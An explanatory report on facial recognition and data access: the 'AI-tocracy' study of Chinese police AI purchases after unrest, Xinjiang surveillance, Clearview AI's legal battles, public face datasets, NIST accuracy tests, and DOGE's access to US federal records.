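The left side is police purchasing of facial recognition in the following quarter. $\gamma_i$ and $\alpha_t$ serve the same purpose as in the contract study, but for prefectures and quarters. $X_i$ stands for local conditions such as income, population and government revenue, whose influence may vary over time. The main coefficient, $\beta$, measures how much more a prefecture buys after a quarter with more unrest than usual.

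The estimate is about 0.20 when measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely a quantity varies. Based on the study's figures, this means that about 18 additional events in a quarter are associated with roughly 0.7 additional police AI contracts in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7. Purchases were only slightly higher before unrest, rose most in the quarter after it, and then fell back. This timing suggests that the police were reacting to unrest rather than preparing for it.

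Police departments also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. Measured in standard deviations, this increase was about twice as large as the increase in AI purchases. A year after buying AI, departments hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits went into desk jobs. Beraja and colleagues take this as evidence that the departments intended to use the systems and didn't buy them for show.

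The news data make these figures less exact than they look. Only about a quarter of the average prefecture's events are protests. The rest are demands, such as calls for a policy change, and threats, such as to boycott. The study's summary table also gives an average of 2.4 events across 8,167 prefecture-quarters, or almost 19,800 events, more than twice the stated total. The article does not explain the difference, so any conversion into numbers of events is uncertain.

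Censorship could also distort the record if some local governments suppress news of protests more than others. The researchers reply that Chinese censors have generally not suppressed news of local unrest, and that event counts from other sources, such as Radio Free Asia, are very similar. They also get similar results when they analyze protests, demands and threats separately, although these differ in political sensitivity. An economic boom is harder to rule out as a source of bias, because it may bring a city both more reporters, whose coverage could make unrest seem more common, and more money for police equipment.

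### Weather as a source of unrest

As with booming cities, something the researchers cannot see might cause both unrest and police purchases, making the two rise together even if neither affects the other. The usual remedy is an instrumental variable, something that affects purchases only by changing the amount of unrest, and Beraja and colleagues used the weather as theirs.

Suppose tensions are high in two similar cities while people are protesting elsewhere in China. Heavy rain keeps people at home in one city, but the other stays dry and has a protest. If the dry city's police then buy more facial recognition technology than the rainy city's police, the cities' economies or politics cannot easily explain the difference, because neither affects where it rains.

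The researchers first predicted unrest from 18 weather measures, such as rain, thunder, wind and visibility, and then related purchases only to the predicted unrest. To avoid choosing the measures themselves, they used LASSO, a statistical method that keeps useful predictors and discards the rest. Weather alone predicted local unrest poorly, so they combined it with whether unrest had occurred anywhere else in China on the same day.

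This gave an effect of 0.35 to 0.38, larger than the estimate from the simple comparison. The direction of the effect seems reliable, because it stayed the same with several other estimation methods and with a much shorter list of weather measures. Its size is less certain, because the method splits the data at random and the median estimate across 100 different splits was 0.24.

The approach also assumes that weather affects police purchases only through unrest. This may not hold in China, where the Safe Cities camera programme covers disaster warnings as well as policing, so a bad storm might lead a city to buy cameras. However, weather alone did not predict AI purchases, and controlling for local income and revenue did not change the result.

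### Effects on later unrest

Whether the technology works is harder to test, because the police buy it where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could make facial recognition appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore asked whether weather that usually brings unrest had a weaker effect in prefectures where the police already held more AI:

$$Unrest_{it} = \beta_1 S_{i,t-1} + \beta_2 W_{it} + \beta_3 (W_{it} \times S_{i,t-1}) + \alpha_t + \gamma_i + \delta_t X_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

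$W_{it}$ measures how favourable the weather is to unrest, and $S_{i,t-1}$ is the stock of AI the police had bought by the previous quarter. A negative $\beta_3$ means the same weather produces less unrest where the stock is larger. In the basic version, $\beta_2$ is 0.92 and $\beta_3$ is –0.23, so a stock one standard deviation above average cuts the weather's effect by a quarter. For AI and cameras bought together, the reduction is about 60 percent. Cameras alone had no detectable effect, which fits the idea that footage is of limited use against protest until software can search it.

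Unlike the weather, the stock of AI is not close to random, and a police force that buys a lot of facial recognition may also have better informers or quicker riot squads. The researchers checked some of these possibilities. Neither past unrest nor the career incentives of local leaders changed the effect of the weather, and controlling for police hiring left the result almost the same.

AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, had no significant effect either. The researchers consider this a crucial check because it suggests that police use matters, rather than a general taste for technology. But the estimates for police AI (–0.23) and other AI (–0.04) are imprecise, and if they are treated as independent, the difference between them could be due to chance.

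National trends are another reason for caution. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that incidents recorded by the China Dissent Monitor have kept rising as surveillance has expanded. The 2022 protests against pandemic lockdowns spread across the country despite heavy monitoring. Carrozza and colleagues accept that there might have been even more protest without the cameras, so these trends are consistent with the weather result. But they show that surveillance has not removed the grievances over wages, land and pollution that bring people on to the street.

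Beraja and colleagues argue that AI contributes to China's political stability and that repression contributes to its AI innovation, but they do not claim that either is the main cause. The title *AI-tocracy* refers to a possible equilibrium in which AI strengthens the regime and the regime's purchases support further AI development.

### Effects on the firms

The researchers measured the second half of this loop using police contracts from prefectures that had above-median unrest in the previous quarter. They call these contracts politically motivated but acknowledge that they do not observe the motive, so the label will include some ordinary traffic or crime projects that happened to follow a protest.

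Within two years, firms that won such a contract had released about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. About five of these were commercial and three or four were for government. The researchers found no sign that the winners had been growing faster beforehand. SCCEI's *Autocracy and AI Innovation*, a Stanford brief on the earlier 2021 draft, put the commercial gain at about four products.

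Firms that won police contracts may still have benefited from having any government customer during a period of unrest. So the researchers also compared them with firms that won contracts from other public bodies, such as banks and hospitals, in prefectures with similar levels of unrest.

| Firms with a police contract after unrest, compared with | Extra products after two years | Of which commercial |
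|---|---|---|
| Firms without a contract | 10.7 | 5.1 |
| Firms with a non-police contract after unrest | 9.8 | 5.5 |
| The same, adjusted for firm size and contract value | 4.0 (not significant) | 2.0 (not significant) |
| The same adjusted comparison, with unrest predicted from weather | 4.1 | 1.6 |

Adjusting for firm size and contract value removes more than half of the estimated advantage. The remainder is statistically indistinguishable from zero when the estimate is based on observed unrest. It is significant when unrest is predicted from the weather, but still far below the headline figure. The researchers argue that adjusting for contract value goes too far, because money is one of the ways a contract helps a firm. That is a fair defence of the claim that police contracts help firms, but it also means that the 10 products include the effect of that money and do not measure the value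 of police data alone.

The 10 products reflect everything that comes with a police contract, including revenue, a demanding customer, practical experience and possibly access to footage. The contract study estimated that richer data alone led to only about two extra commercial products over three years. *AI-tocracy* adds only indirect evidence on data. Firms again produced more data-management software after a police contract, but this does not show that they could reuse the data in other products.

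In an MIT news report on the research, *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges* (Dizikes, 2023), the economist Avi Goldfarb praises the study for documenting a feedback loop between the use of facial recognition against unrest and "the development and training of AI models". The study has data on the development of software products, but not on what any model was trained on.

If most of the benefit comes from having a large and reliable customer, other governments can provide much of it without handing over recordings of their citizens. Beraja and colleagues make a related comparison with DARPA, the US military research agency whose spending helped create the internet. Firms also seem to benefit from police contracts without local unrest. The researchers found that contracts awarded after quiet quarters did not help commercial software noticeably less than those awarded after unrest, although any difference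 favoured the contracts that followed unrest.

### Exports and other firms

The researchers used exports as a sign that the new products could compete internationally. Firms with a police contract after unrest were 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms with a non-police contract, which the researchers describe as a tripling. This estimate rests on just 176 export deals among 7,837 firms. Only 1 percent of the firms with such police contracts exported between 2014 and 2021. The estimated effect can exceed that share because the calculation gives more weight to companies with many subsidiaries, so a few large groups may account for much of it.

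The export records are also a poor guide to quality. They come partly from a bibliography on sales of surveillance technology to governments, which may choose a supplier for its price or political ties. Accuracy tests measure quality more directly. In the US government ranking that the study cites, Chinese companies held the top four places for facial recognition, but Chinese and Russian companies together held only five of the top ten.

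A contract might also help its winner at the expense of competitors, for example by drawing away their engineers. The researchers found no such loss among facial recognition firms without contracts, whether they were based near the unrest, based near a winning firm or owned by the same parent company. Those near the unrest released about 24 more products in the two years after it. That is more than twice the gain of the firms that won contracts, so it is hard to believe that the contracts caused it. Unrest may instead tend to occur where the software industry is already growing fast, which is the problem the weather method was meant to solve.

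The study covers only facial recognition firms. Beraja and colleagues note that they cannot tell whether the contracts drew money and talent away from other kinds of AI, so the results do not establish that Chinese AI as a whole gained.

### Xinjiang

The most severe documented harm from police surveillance is in Xinjiang, where a police system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) flags people for lawful behaviour. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) uses leaked material, human rights investigations and procurement notices to describe how it works. The platform takes in camera footage, phone and electricity records, biometric, medical and location data, and a database of second-hand cars. Officials can add reports that someone has donated to a mosque or preached without permission.

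Some cameras that feed the platform run "Uyghur detection" software, which sorts people by apparent ethnicity. Developers normally train such a classifier on faces labelled by ethnic group, so the data that improve it also make discrimination easier to automate. Little public information is available about what the platform's models were trained on.

The decision to detain someone depends on much cruder technology. According to Sania and colleagues, the platform applies simple fixed rules to the data and does not use machine learning to predict who is dangerous. Signs of suspicion have included emotions, facial expressions and changes in the skin's pores. Better training data would not make such a system fair, because the system can identify a person correctly and still flag them for something harmless.

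The gains that Beraja and colleagues measured remain when they exclude Xinjiang. Their main analysis already omits contracts with provincial governments, which issued almost 40 percent of the region's police AI contracts. Chinese firms could therefore have gained commercially from police contracts without the worst abuses, though ordinary police contracts also help the authorities suppress protest.

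### American trade restrictions

The United States has responded by restricting trade with the companies involved. In October 2019 the Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List, citing their part in the repression, mass detention and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. Exporters need a licence to supply a listed organisation with goods, software or technology covered by US export rules. Twenty of the organisations were police bodies in Xinjiang, and eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the facial recognition developers SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. The department added CloudWalk, another facial recognition company, in 2020.

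In December 2021 the Treasury also barred Americans from buying publicly traded securities of SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and CloudWalk. Entity List entries have no expiry date, and all six companies were still on the list at the end of 2025.

The US export restrictions apply to Hikvision, Yitu and Megvii, which are among the companies whose growth *AI-tocracy* examines. These companies can still win Chinese police contracts and train their software on any footage the contracts allow, but their suppliers need a US licence to sell them American chips.

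## Clearview AI and the face data available to Western firms

Public web pages are another source of face data besides police cameras. People have posted billions of photographs on them, often with names attached. Clearview AI, a company based in New York, copied these photographs without asking the people in them and sold police forces a way to search the collection.

### A search engine for faces

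Clearview uses crawlers, programs that move from page to page across the web, to look for pictures of faces. Its software turns each face into a list of numbers, called a facial vector, and stores it with the picture. A client uploads a picture of an unknown person and gets back the stored pictures with the most similar vectors, according to the British tribunal decision *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (Williams, Church and Butler, 2025). The results link to the pages where Clearview found the pictures, so a search can reveal someone's name, relationships, politics and religion, as the federal appeals judge Hamilton (2026) points out in *In re Clearview AI*.

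Clearview's database held about 3 billion images in early 2020. The company claimed more than 10 billion by March 2022, according to *€ 20 Mio Fine for Clearview AI in Italy* (2022), a notice from the Austrian privacy group noyb. Fortune (2024) reported a claim of more than 50 billion, and Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reported one of more than 60 billion. Sixty billion is 2,000 times the 30 million facial images that the police system in Heilongjiang had to be able to handle.

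These pictures are mainly for searching rather than for training a model. A bigger database is more likely to contain the person the police are looking for, but it does not make the model better at telling faces apart, and it makes the search harder because it contains more people who look alike. The pictures could also train a model, because web pages often show the same person several times and give a name, whereas street footage lacks such labels.

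Clearview's early customers included private companies that wanted to identify people in their own surveillance footage. The company now sells only to government agencies and their contractors. Police at Nashville's airport have used its software since May 2020, according to Pipitone's *BNA Police Have Used Clearview AI Facial Recognition Since 2020*. The federal Bureau of Indian Affairs recently sought six accounts for missing-person cases, according to *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (Kimery, 2026). *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes a company prototype that could follow up a match with automated research into the person's background and associates.

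### The Illinois law and the American settlements

The most effective American law against this kind of collection is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires written consent for scans of face geometry. It lets people claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. If Clearview had negligently scanned a million Illinois residents, it could owe $1 billion, over four times its estimated value in January 2024. Larger companies have settled claims under the Act, with Facebook paying $650 million, Google $100 million, TikTok $92 million and Snap $35 million.

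The lawsuits against Clearview began in January 2020, after The New York Times revealed what the company was doing. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued in an Illinois court that May and settled two years later. The settlement permanently bars Clearview from giving private parties access to its database unless it complies with the Illinois Act. Clearview also had to let Illinois residents opt out, and it had to stop serving the state's agencies and local police for five years. Federal agencies and police in other states could keep using the database.

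A separate group of lawsuits, combined in a federal court in Chicago, sought money for everyone in the United States whose face was in the database. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so the lawyers negotiated a share in the company. If Clearview went public or was sold, the claimants would receive the equivalent of a 23 percent stake, worth about $51.75 million at the January 2024 valuation. A court-appointed settlement master could instead demand 17 percent of the revenue Clearview had earned since the court's final approval. The settlement placed no new limits on what Clearview could collect.

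The district court approved these terms in March 2025, but the appeals court threw out the approval on 13 July 2026. Illinois residents were to receive ten shares each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. Nobody had represented that last group separately in the negotiations. The case has gone back to the district court, which must approve any new settlement.

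Two members of the class had also objected that class members would profit from the growth of the business that had invaded their privacy. The appeals court did not consider this a reason to reject the settlement, nor did it require the settlement to restrict Clearview's business. Hamilton noted that the objectors had identified no statute that the company's current practices clearly violated. Clearview has extended its opt-out to states such as California and Virginia when new privacy laws required it. American law has narrowed Clearview's market and let some residents opt out, but it has not stopped the company's scraping.

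### Unpaid fines in the European Union

European data protection authorities objected to the collection itself. Four of them have fined Clearview under the GDPR, for a total of €95.7 million.

| Authority | Date of decision | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 10 February 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | 13 July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 17 October 2022 | €20 million |
| France, for ignoring its earlier order | 13 April 2023 | €5.2 million |
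| Netherlands | 16 May 2024 | €30.5 million |

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, has published summaries of the decisions. The Dutch authority found that Clearview had no legal basis for processing the pictures and had broken the GDPR's ban on processing biometric data, according to *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*. Clearview had also failed to inform people properly and had left two access requests unanswered. The EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2022) and *Hellenic DPA fines Clearview AI 20 million euros* (2022) show that the Italian and Greek authorities relied on many of the same GDPR articles.

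France gave Clearview two months to delete the data of people in the country and prove that it had done so. France received no proof and imposed an additional fine, according to the EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2023). Hoan Ton-That, then Clearview's chief executive, had responded to the original decision by saying that the company could not identify the people concerned because a photograph does not show whether someone is French.

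Clearview has not paid the EU fines, according to noyb. It has no office in the EU, so the authorities have little to seize. The company did not formally object to the Dutch decision and so lost the right to appeal, as Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million* reports. The Dutch authority then began looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible. It also warned Dutch organisations that they could expect heavy fines if they used Clearview, and those fines would be easier to enforce because the organisations are within its jurisdiction.

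In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors against Clearview AI and its managers. PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail* explains that the complaint relies on section 63 of Austria's Data Protection Act, which makes some GDPR violations a crime. The complaint is a request to prosecute, not a criminal charge as the article's title suggests. If prosecutors take it up, executives could face prison, which is harder to ignore than a fine against a company with no European assets.

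### The British dispute over jurisdiction

Clearview has fought its fine through the courts in Britain, unlike in the EU. The Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection authority, fined the company £7,552,800 in May 2022 and ordered it to delete the data of UK residents. A tribunal quashed the fine in 2023, as Privacy International's *Tribunal Confirms Clearview AI Bound by GDPR* recounts. The tribunal held that the Commissioner had no power over a foreign company whose clients were foreign law enforcement and security bodies.

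The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision on 6 October 2025. The version of the GDPR that Britain kept after leaving the EU applies to a company abroad if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. The judges decided that a company can monitor people by automatically collecting, sorting and storing their data for possible profiling later, even if no human watches them. The law can also cover a company whose clients do the monitoring. The judges rejected the argument that Clearview's work for foreign states put it outside the law, because the exemption Clearview relied on covers only activities that states have reserved to themselves.

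Clearview obtained permission to appeal in December 2025, according to ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal scheduled the hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026. Clearview disputes that it monitors anyone's behaviour, that its work relates to monitoring by its clients, and that the law covers services to foreign states. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the argument about foreign states matters only if the court finds that Clearview does not itself monitor people. Even if the Commissioner wins on all these points, a lower tribunal still has to decide whether the fine and the order were justified.

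The deletion order may matter more to Clearview than the fine. Clearview argues that the order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). If the company really cannot tell which faces belong to people in Britain, it would have to delete far more than British data to comply fully.

### The AI Act's ban on scraping faces

The EU has also banned Clearview's method, without naming the company. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that build or enlarge facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet or security camera footage. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under the GDPR, an authority has to examine the legal basis for the processing, but under the AI Act a company cannot argue that its interests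 outweigh those of the people in the pictures.

The ban does much less to limit training data. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission takes the view that the ban does not cover face databases used only to train or test models, as long as nobody uses them to identify the people in them. A developer may therefore scrape faces for training without breaching Article 5, although the GDPR still applies. The Act also covers only systems sold or used in the EU, or whose output is used there. It gives European authorities no obvious power over a search by an American police officer in the United States, even if the face belongs to a European.

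### Orders to delete models

Deleting photographs does not delete a model trained on them, so the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sometimes ordered companies to delete their models as well. The FTC has no special power over biometric data, so it relies on its authority over unfair or deceptive business practices and has to show that the company misled or harmed consumers.

Everalbum, the photo storage company that the FTC ordered to delete its models in 2021, had taken millions of faces from its users' pictures. According to the FTC, Everalbum combined these faces with public face datasets between 2017 and 2019 and trained facial recognition software, some of which it used in a product for business customers. Everalbum had told users that it would not apply facial recognition unless they turned it on. But for most users it was on by default, and until April 2019 they could not turn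 it off. The exceptions were users in the EU and in Illinois, Texas and Washington, the three American states with biometric privacy laws.

The order had a limited effect on the company. By 2021 it had closed the photo app and was selling facial recognition under the name Paravision. It said it had already released a new model in September 2020, trained without the users' pictures. Paravision has since remained one of the leading American developers. Deletion removes what a company gained from unlawful data, but doesn't prevent it from training a replacement if it has other data.

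In December 2023 the FTC reached a similar settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The system had wrongly flagged thousands of customers. The FTC barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and told it to delete the images it had collected, along with any algorithms developed from them. Rite Aid also had to tell its suppliers to do the same.

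Neither case established a general rule that a company must delete a model trained on scraped photographs. Everalbum had made promises to its own users, whereas most people in Clearview's database have never dealt with the company. The ACLU settlement restricted access to Clearview's database but did not require the company to destroy its software. EU authorities can also order the deletion of an unlawfully trained model in some circumstances, but an order against a company with no presence in Europe would face the same obstacle as the fines.

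### Public face datasets used in China

Western institutions also gave face data away. In 2016 Microsoft released MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset of about 10 million pictures of roughly 100,000 people. Its researchers had gathered the pictures from the web without asking for the people's consent. They described the people as celebrities, but the dataset included journalists, academics and activists, some of them critics of surveillance.

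Researchers at the Chinese companies SenseTime, Megvii and Alibaba, and at IBM, Nvidia and Hitachi, used pictures from MS-Celeb-1M in published research, though the companies did not necessarily use them in their products. Microsoft withdrew the dataset in 2019 after the Financial Times reported on it, but other researchers had already copied it and continued to train models on cleaned-up versions. A public dataset is even harder to recall than a company's own collection because its publisher does not control the copies.

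Some of the released material resembled police footage. Duke University in North Carolina published video from eight campus cameras that showed more than 2,000 people walking from one camera's view to another. Researchers, including some at Chinese companies and universities, used it to develop software that follows a person between cameras. Duke also withdrew its dataset in 2019.

Chinese researchers have also built public datasets from the web. In 2021 a team from Tsinghua University, the company XForwardAI and other institutions published WebFace260M, with 260 million pictures of 4 million people. Removing errors and duplicates left 42 million pictures of 2 million people. A model trained on that cleaned set ranked third among 430 entries in a US government test, which is strong evidence that a developer can rank near the top without police footage.

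### Accuracy in US government tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the test. Developers from any country can submit software to its tests, and NIST runs the software on photographs the developers have not seen.

One important measure is the false negative identification rate. NIST searches a large database for people who are in it and counts how often the software fails to find them. If 1,000 such searches produce two failures, the rate is 0.2 percent. A developer could reduce failures by accepting weaker matches, but then the software would identify the wrong person more often. NIST therefore also compares programs at a fixed rate of false matches.

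NIST tested facial recognition software on a database of 26.6 million photographs and reported in 2018 that the best software failed in about 0.2 percent of searches, compared with 4 percent in 2014. It attributed the improvement to deep neural networks, the kind of trained model described earlier. Microsoft and the Chinese company Yitu were both near the top in 2018. In 2025 the Japanese company NEC announced that it had come first in a search among 12 million people, with an error rate of 0.07 percent.

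Chinese companies have often done very well in these tests, but in the 2020s SenseTime and CloudWalk have shared the leading group with Idemia from France and the American firms Paravision and ROC. Clearview ranked among the top ten of more than 300 entries when it first took part in 2021. On good portrait photographs, the leading programs differ by only a fraction of a percentage point, so a lower rank can make very little difference in practice. The rankings cover only companies that take part, which Google and Apple have generally not done.

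This record does not support Harvard Magazine's claim that Western firms "languished", at least on accuracy. The largest Western companies also had large collections of face pictures. In 2014 Facebook described a model trained on 4.4 million labelled pictures of about 4,000 of its users. In 2015 Google reported training one on 100 million to 200 million pictures of about 8 million people. Those collections predate most of the Chinese contracts in the police study.

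The law and public opposition did affect how these companies used their data. In June 2020, during protests over police violence, IBM left the general facial recognition business, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to American police. Facebook turned off facial recognition on its social network in November 2021 and deleted the face templates of more than a billion people. It cited public concern and unclear rules, and had recently agreed to the $650 million Illinois settlement. Privacy law may therefore have reduced the number of Western products without making the remaining ones less accurate.

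The variety of training data can matter as much as the quantity. In 2019 NIST tested 189 facial recognition programs and found that many of them mistook two different people for the same person far more often when the people were Asian or African American than when they were white. Some programs developed in Asia showed no such gap between Asian and white faces. NIST suggested that more diverse training data might explain this, though it had not examined the data the developers used. An American company with millions of pictures could still lack the ones it needs for customers in Asia.

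NIST's main rankings also rely mostly on mugshots, visa photographs and pictures taken at borders. They do not measure how well software follows a person through a crowd from one street camera to the next. Police video is the data closest to that task, and web photographs are a poor substitute. If police contracts have given Chinese developers a technical lead, it is more likely to be in tracking people on video than in matching portraits.

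## US federal records and AI developers

Federal agencies hold records that no company could scrape from the web, such as tax returns, earnings histories and veterans' medical files. Since January 2025 the Trump administration has pushed agencies to pool these records, and judges have found several of the transfers unlawful. Nearly all the known transfers were between government offices. There is no public evidence that any AI developer received the pooled records to train a model. Developers have trained models on other federal data, which agencies released on purpose.

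### The Privacy Act of 1974

In the 1960s, officials proposed a computer centre that would combine the files of different agencies, probably by Social Security number. The proposal caused an outcry, and Congress passed the Privacy Act partly to prevent such a data bank, according to the federal district court ruling in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (Sooknanan, 2026).

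The Privacy Act protects US citizens and permanent residents, but not most other immigrants. It defines a record as information about a person that an agency keeps with a name, number, fingerprint or other identifier. Its limits on disclosure apply when the agency retrieves records by such an identifier, so they would generally not cover camera footage that officials can search only by date and place.

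An agency may not disclose a covered record to anyone, including another agency, without the written consent of the person it is about. The Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act of 1974* sets out 12 exceptions. One allows disclosure to the agency's own staff if they need the record for their work. Another allows disclosure to researchers for statistical purposes, in a form that does not identify anyone. The most contested exception allows disclosure for a "routine use". The agency must have announced the use in a published notice, and the use must be compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. Courts look for a "meaningful degree of convergence" between the purpose of the disclosure and the purpose of the collection.

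This test resembles purpose limitation in EU law. A tax agency could probably justify a model that finds false refund claims, because it collects returns to assess tax. It would have much more trouble justifying a bank's credit-scoring model. In practice, agencies have applied the exception loosely, and the privacy group EPIC complains in *The Privacy Act of 1974* that they have exploited it to get around the rules on sharing. Law enforcement agencies can also exempt themselves from parts of the Act.

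In 1988 Congress added rules for computer matching, in which agencies compare their databases to find people who appear in both. The agencies need a written agreement, and the amendment states that it does not authorise a national data bank.

A company that runs a system of records for an agency must follow the Privacy Act's requirements for that system, and its employees face the same criminal penalties as officials. It can work on the records for the agency but has no general right to use them in its own products. It is doubtful whether the Act covers a model trained on the records, since a model's parameters do not normally contain a person's name or number. China's camera regulations have a similar gap. The White House budget office partly closed the US gap in April 2025, when it told agencies that new AI contracts must forbid suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government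 data without the agency's explicit consent. Even if an agency consents, the Privacy Act would still apply to any personal records.

### The Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment limits how the government obtains information much more than it limits what happens to that information afterwards. In 2020, Baltimore's police hired a company to photograph most of the city from planes for up to 12 hours a day. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that the programme probably violated the Amendment, because the police could use the images to reconstruct people's movements over several days. The ruling did not address whether the company could use the images to improve its software.

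Most federal records come from people who had to file a tax return or apply for a benefit. When one agency passes lawfully collected information to another, courts do not usually treat the transfer as a new search. The Supreme Court has also never settled whether the Constitution separately protects people against disclosure of what the government already knows about them. The disputes since 2025 have therefore been argued mainly under statutes.

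### The order on information silos

On 20 March 2025, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14243* (2025) on "information silos". The order presents data sharing between agencies as a way to cut duplication and detect overpayments and fraud. Agency heads must give designated federal officials full and prompt access to unclassified records. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), they must also secure "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money, including data in third-party databases.

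The order gives access to federal officials and makes no provision for supplying training data to companies. By itself, it cannot override the Privacy Act, so agencies still need consent or an exception for each disclosure of covered records. A House bill from December 2025, *H.R. 6749*, would write the order into law.

### Access by the Department of Government Efficiency

Much of the early access went to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team that Trump created on his first day back in office and Elon Musk led. Its most disputed target was the Social Security Administration (SSA). The SSA's master file, Numident, holds names, Social Security numbers, dates and places of birth, and indications of citizenship.

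A district court in Maryland restricted DOGE's access in March and April 2025, and the Supreme Court lifted the restrictions that June during the appeal. In January 2026 the government corrected its account and conceded that a DOGE employee had signed an agreement to share SSA data with a political group that wanted to overturn election results, and that staff had used an unauthorised server. GovExec's *Appeals court clears the way for DOGE to access Social Security data* (2026) reports that two DOGE associates had also received access to sensitive data after the court's first order forbade it.

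The appeals court called these admissions "alarming" but vacated the restrictions on 10 April 2026, because it judged them on the evidence available a year earlier. Four days later the Maryland judge let the plaintiffs start collecting evidence. In the Social Security Administration's *Motion to Rescind or Stay Court’s April 14 Order as Improvidently Granted* (2026), the government argued that the agency no longer had a DOGE team and that the case was moot. The judge rejected the motion on 26 June in Hollander (2026), *AFSCME v. Social Security Administration*.

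Two whistleblower complaints bear most directly on where the data went. Charles Borges, the SSA's former chief data officer, said that DOGE staff had copied Numident to a cloud server without the standard protections. Another whistleblower said that a former DOGE engineer had put Numident and death records on a thumb drive and planned to share them with a new employer, a government contractor. FedScoop's *SSA sued by watchdog over nonresponses to DOGE-related FOIA requests* (2026) describes both complaints and a lawsuit that the watchdog American Oversight filed in November to obtain the agency's messages about them. If the second allegation is true, it is the closest known case to a transfer of these records to a private company, but nobody has shown that the company trained a model on them. A list of names, Social Security numbers and birth dates could help software match identities but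 would be of almost no use for training a language model.

The strongest court ruling against DOGE came in New York on 20 October 2026. Judge Denise Cote ruled that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, had broken the law by giving DOGE access to its systems. Those systems hold records on tens of millions of current, former and prospective federal workers. Trujillo (2026), a lawyer for the plaintiffs, writes in the post *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* that OPM had violated both the Privacy Act's limits on disclosure and its duty to keep records secure. The government argued that the matter was over because DOGE's temporary organisation had ended in July. Cote replied that DOGE's work could continue under the same executive order.

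The judge has not yet chosen a remedy, and the workers want her to order that any extracted data be deleted, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026). An order to delete the data would not by itself cover a model trained on it, but no such model is known to exist.

Other courts have been more favourable to the government. According to Bloomberg Law's *Early Block on DOGE Access to Data Vacated by Appeals Court*, a federal appeals court in August 2025 lifted an early block on DOGE's access to data at OPM, the Treasury and the Education Department, including tax records and health histories. That court was deciding whether the plaintiffs were likely to win, whereas Cote ruled after seeing the evidence about OPM.

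At the Treasury, one DOGE employee had access to three federal payment systems in January and February 2025, according to *Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit Shifts to Fight Over Employment Status* reports that the health department gave DOGE clinical information about Medicare patients, which a judge found was outside the purpose of Trump's orders. Clinical records would be worth far more to a developer than Numident. Again, the known recipients worked for the government.

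### AI software used on federal records

The Washington Post reported in February 2025 that DOGE staff had put sensitive Education Department data into AI software hosted on Microsoft's cloud. In May 2025 Reuters reported that DOGE was using a customised version of Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, to analyse government data. Reuters could not establish which data staff had entered or how they had set up the system.

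Whether the developer gained anything depends on those details. A company can host a model without ever seeing what the customer types, or it can keep the inputs and train later versions on them. Specialists told Reuters that xAI might benefit from training on the inputs, but there is no public evidence that it did.

In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave Palantir, which sells data analysis software, a $30 million contract for a system to help select people for deportation and track their cases. Palantir says it processes data that its customers control. It gains revenue and practical experience from such work, which may be among the reasons Chinese software firms grew after police contracts. It is unknown whether Palantir has also used federal records to improve its own models.

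### Tax and citizenship records in immigration enforcement

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed in 2025 to help Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) find people suspected of living in the country unlawfully. ICE asked for the last known addresses of up to 1.28 million people, and the IRS handed over 47,289 records before a court stopped it. Since the 1970s, federal tax law has allowed such disclosures only under strict conditions. One condition is that ICE supply the taxpayer's address itself, but the IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it was not a real ZIP code.

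An appeals court unanimously upheld the block on 8 September 2026. When the government complained that the block hindered law enforcement, Judge Cornelia Pillard called this "a gripe with Congress, not the court" (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*). She also criticised the IRS for processing millions of records automatically without reviewing them individually. The IRS did this by matching entries in two lists, which requires no trained model.

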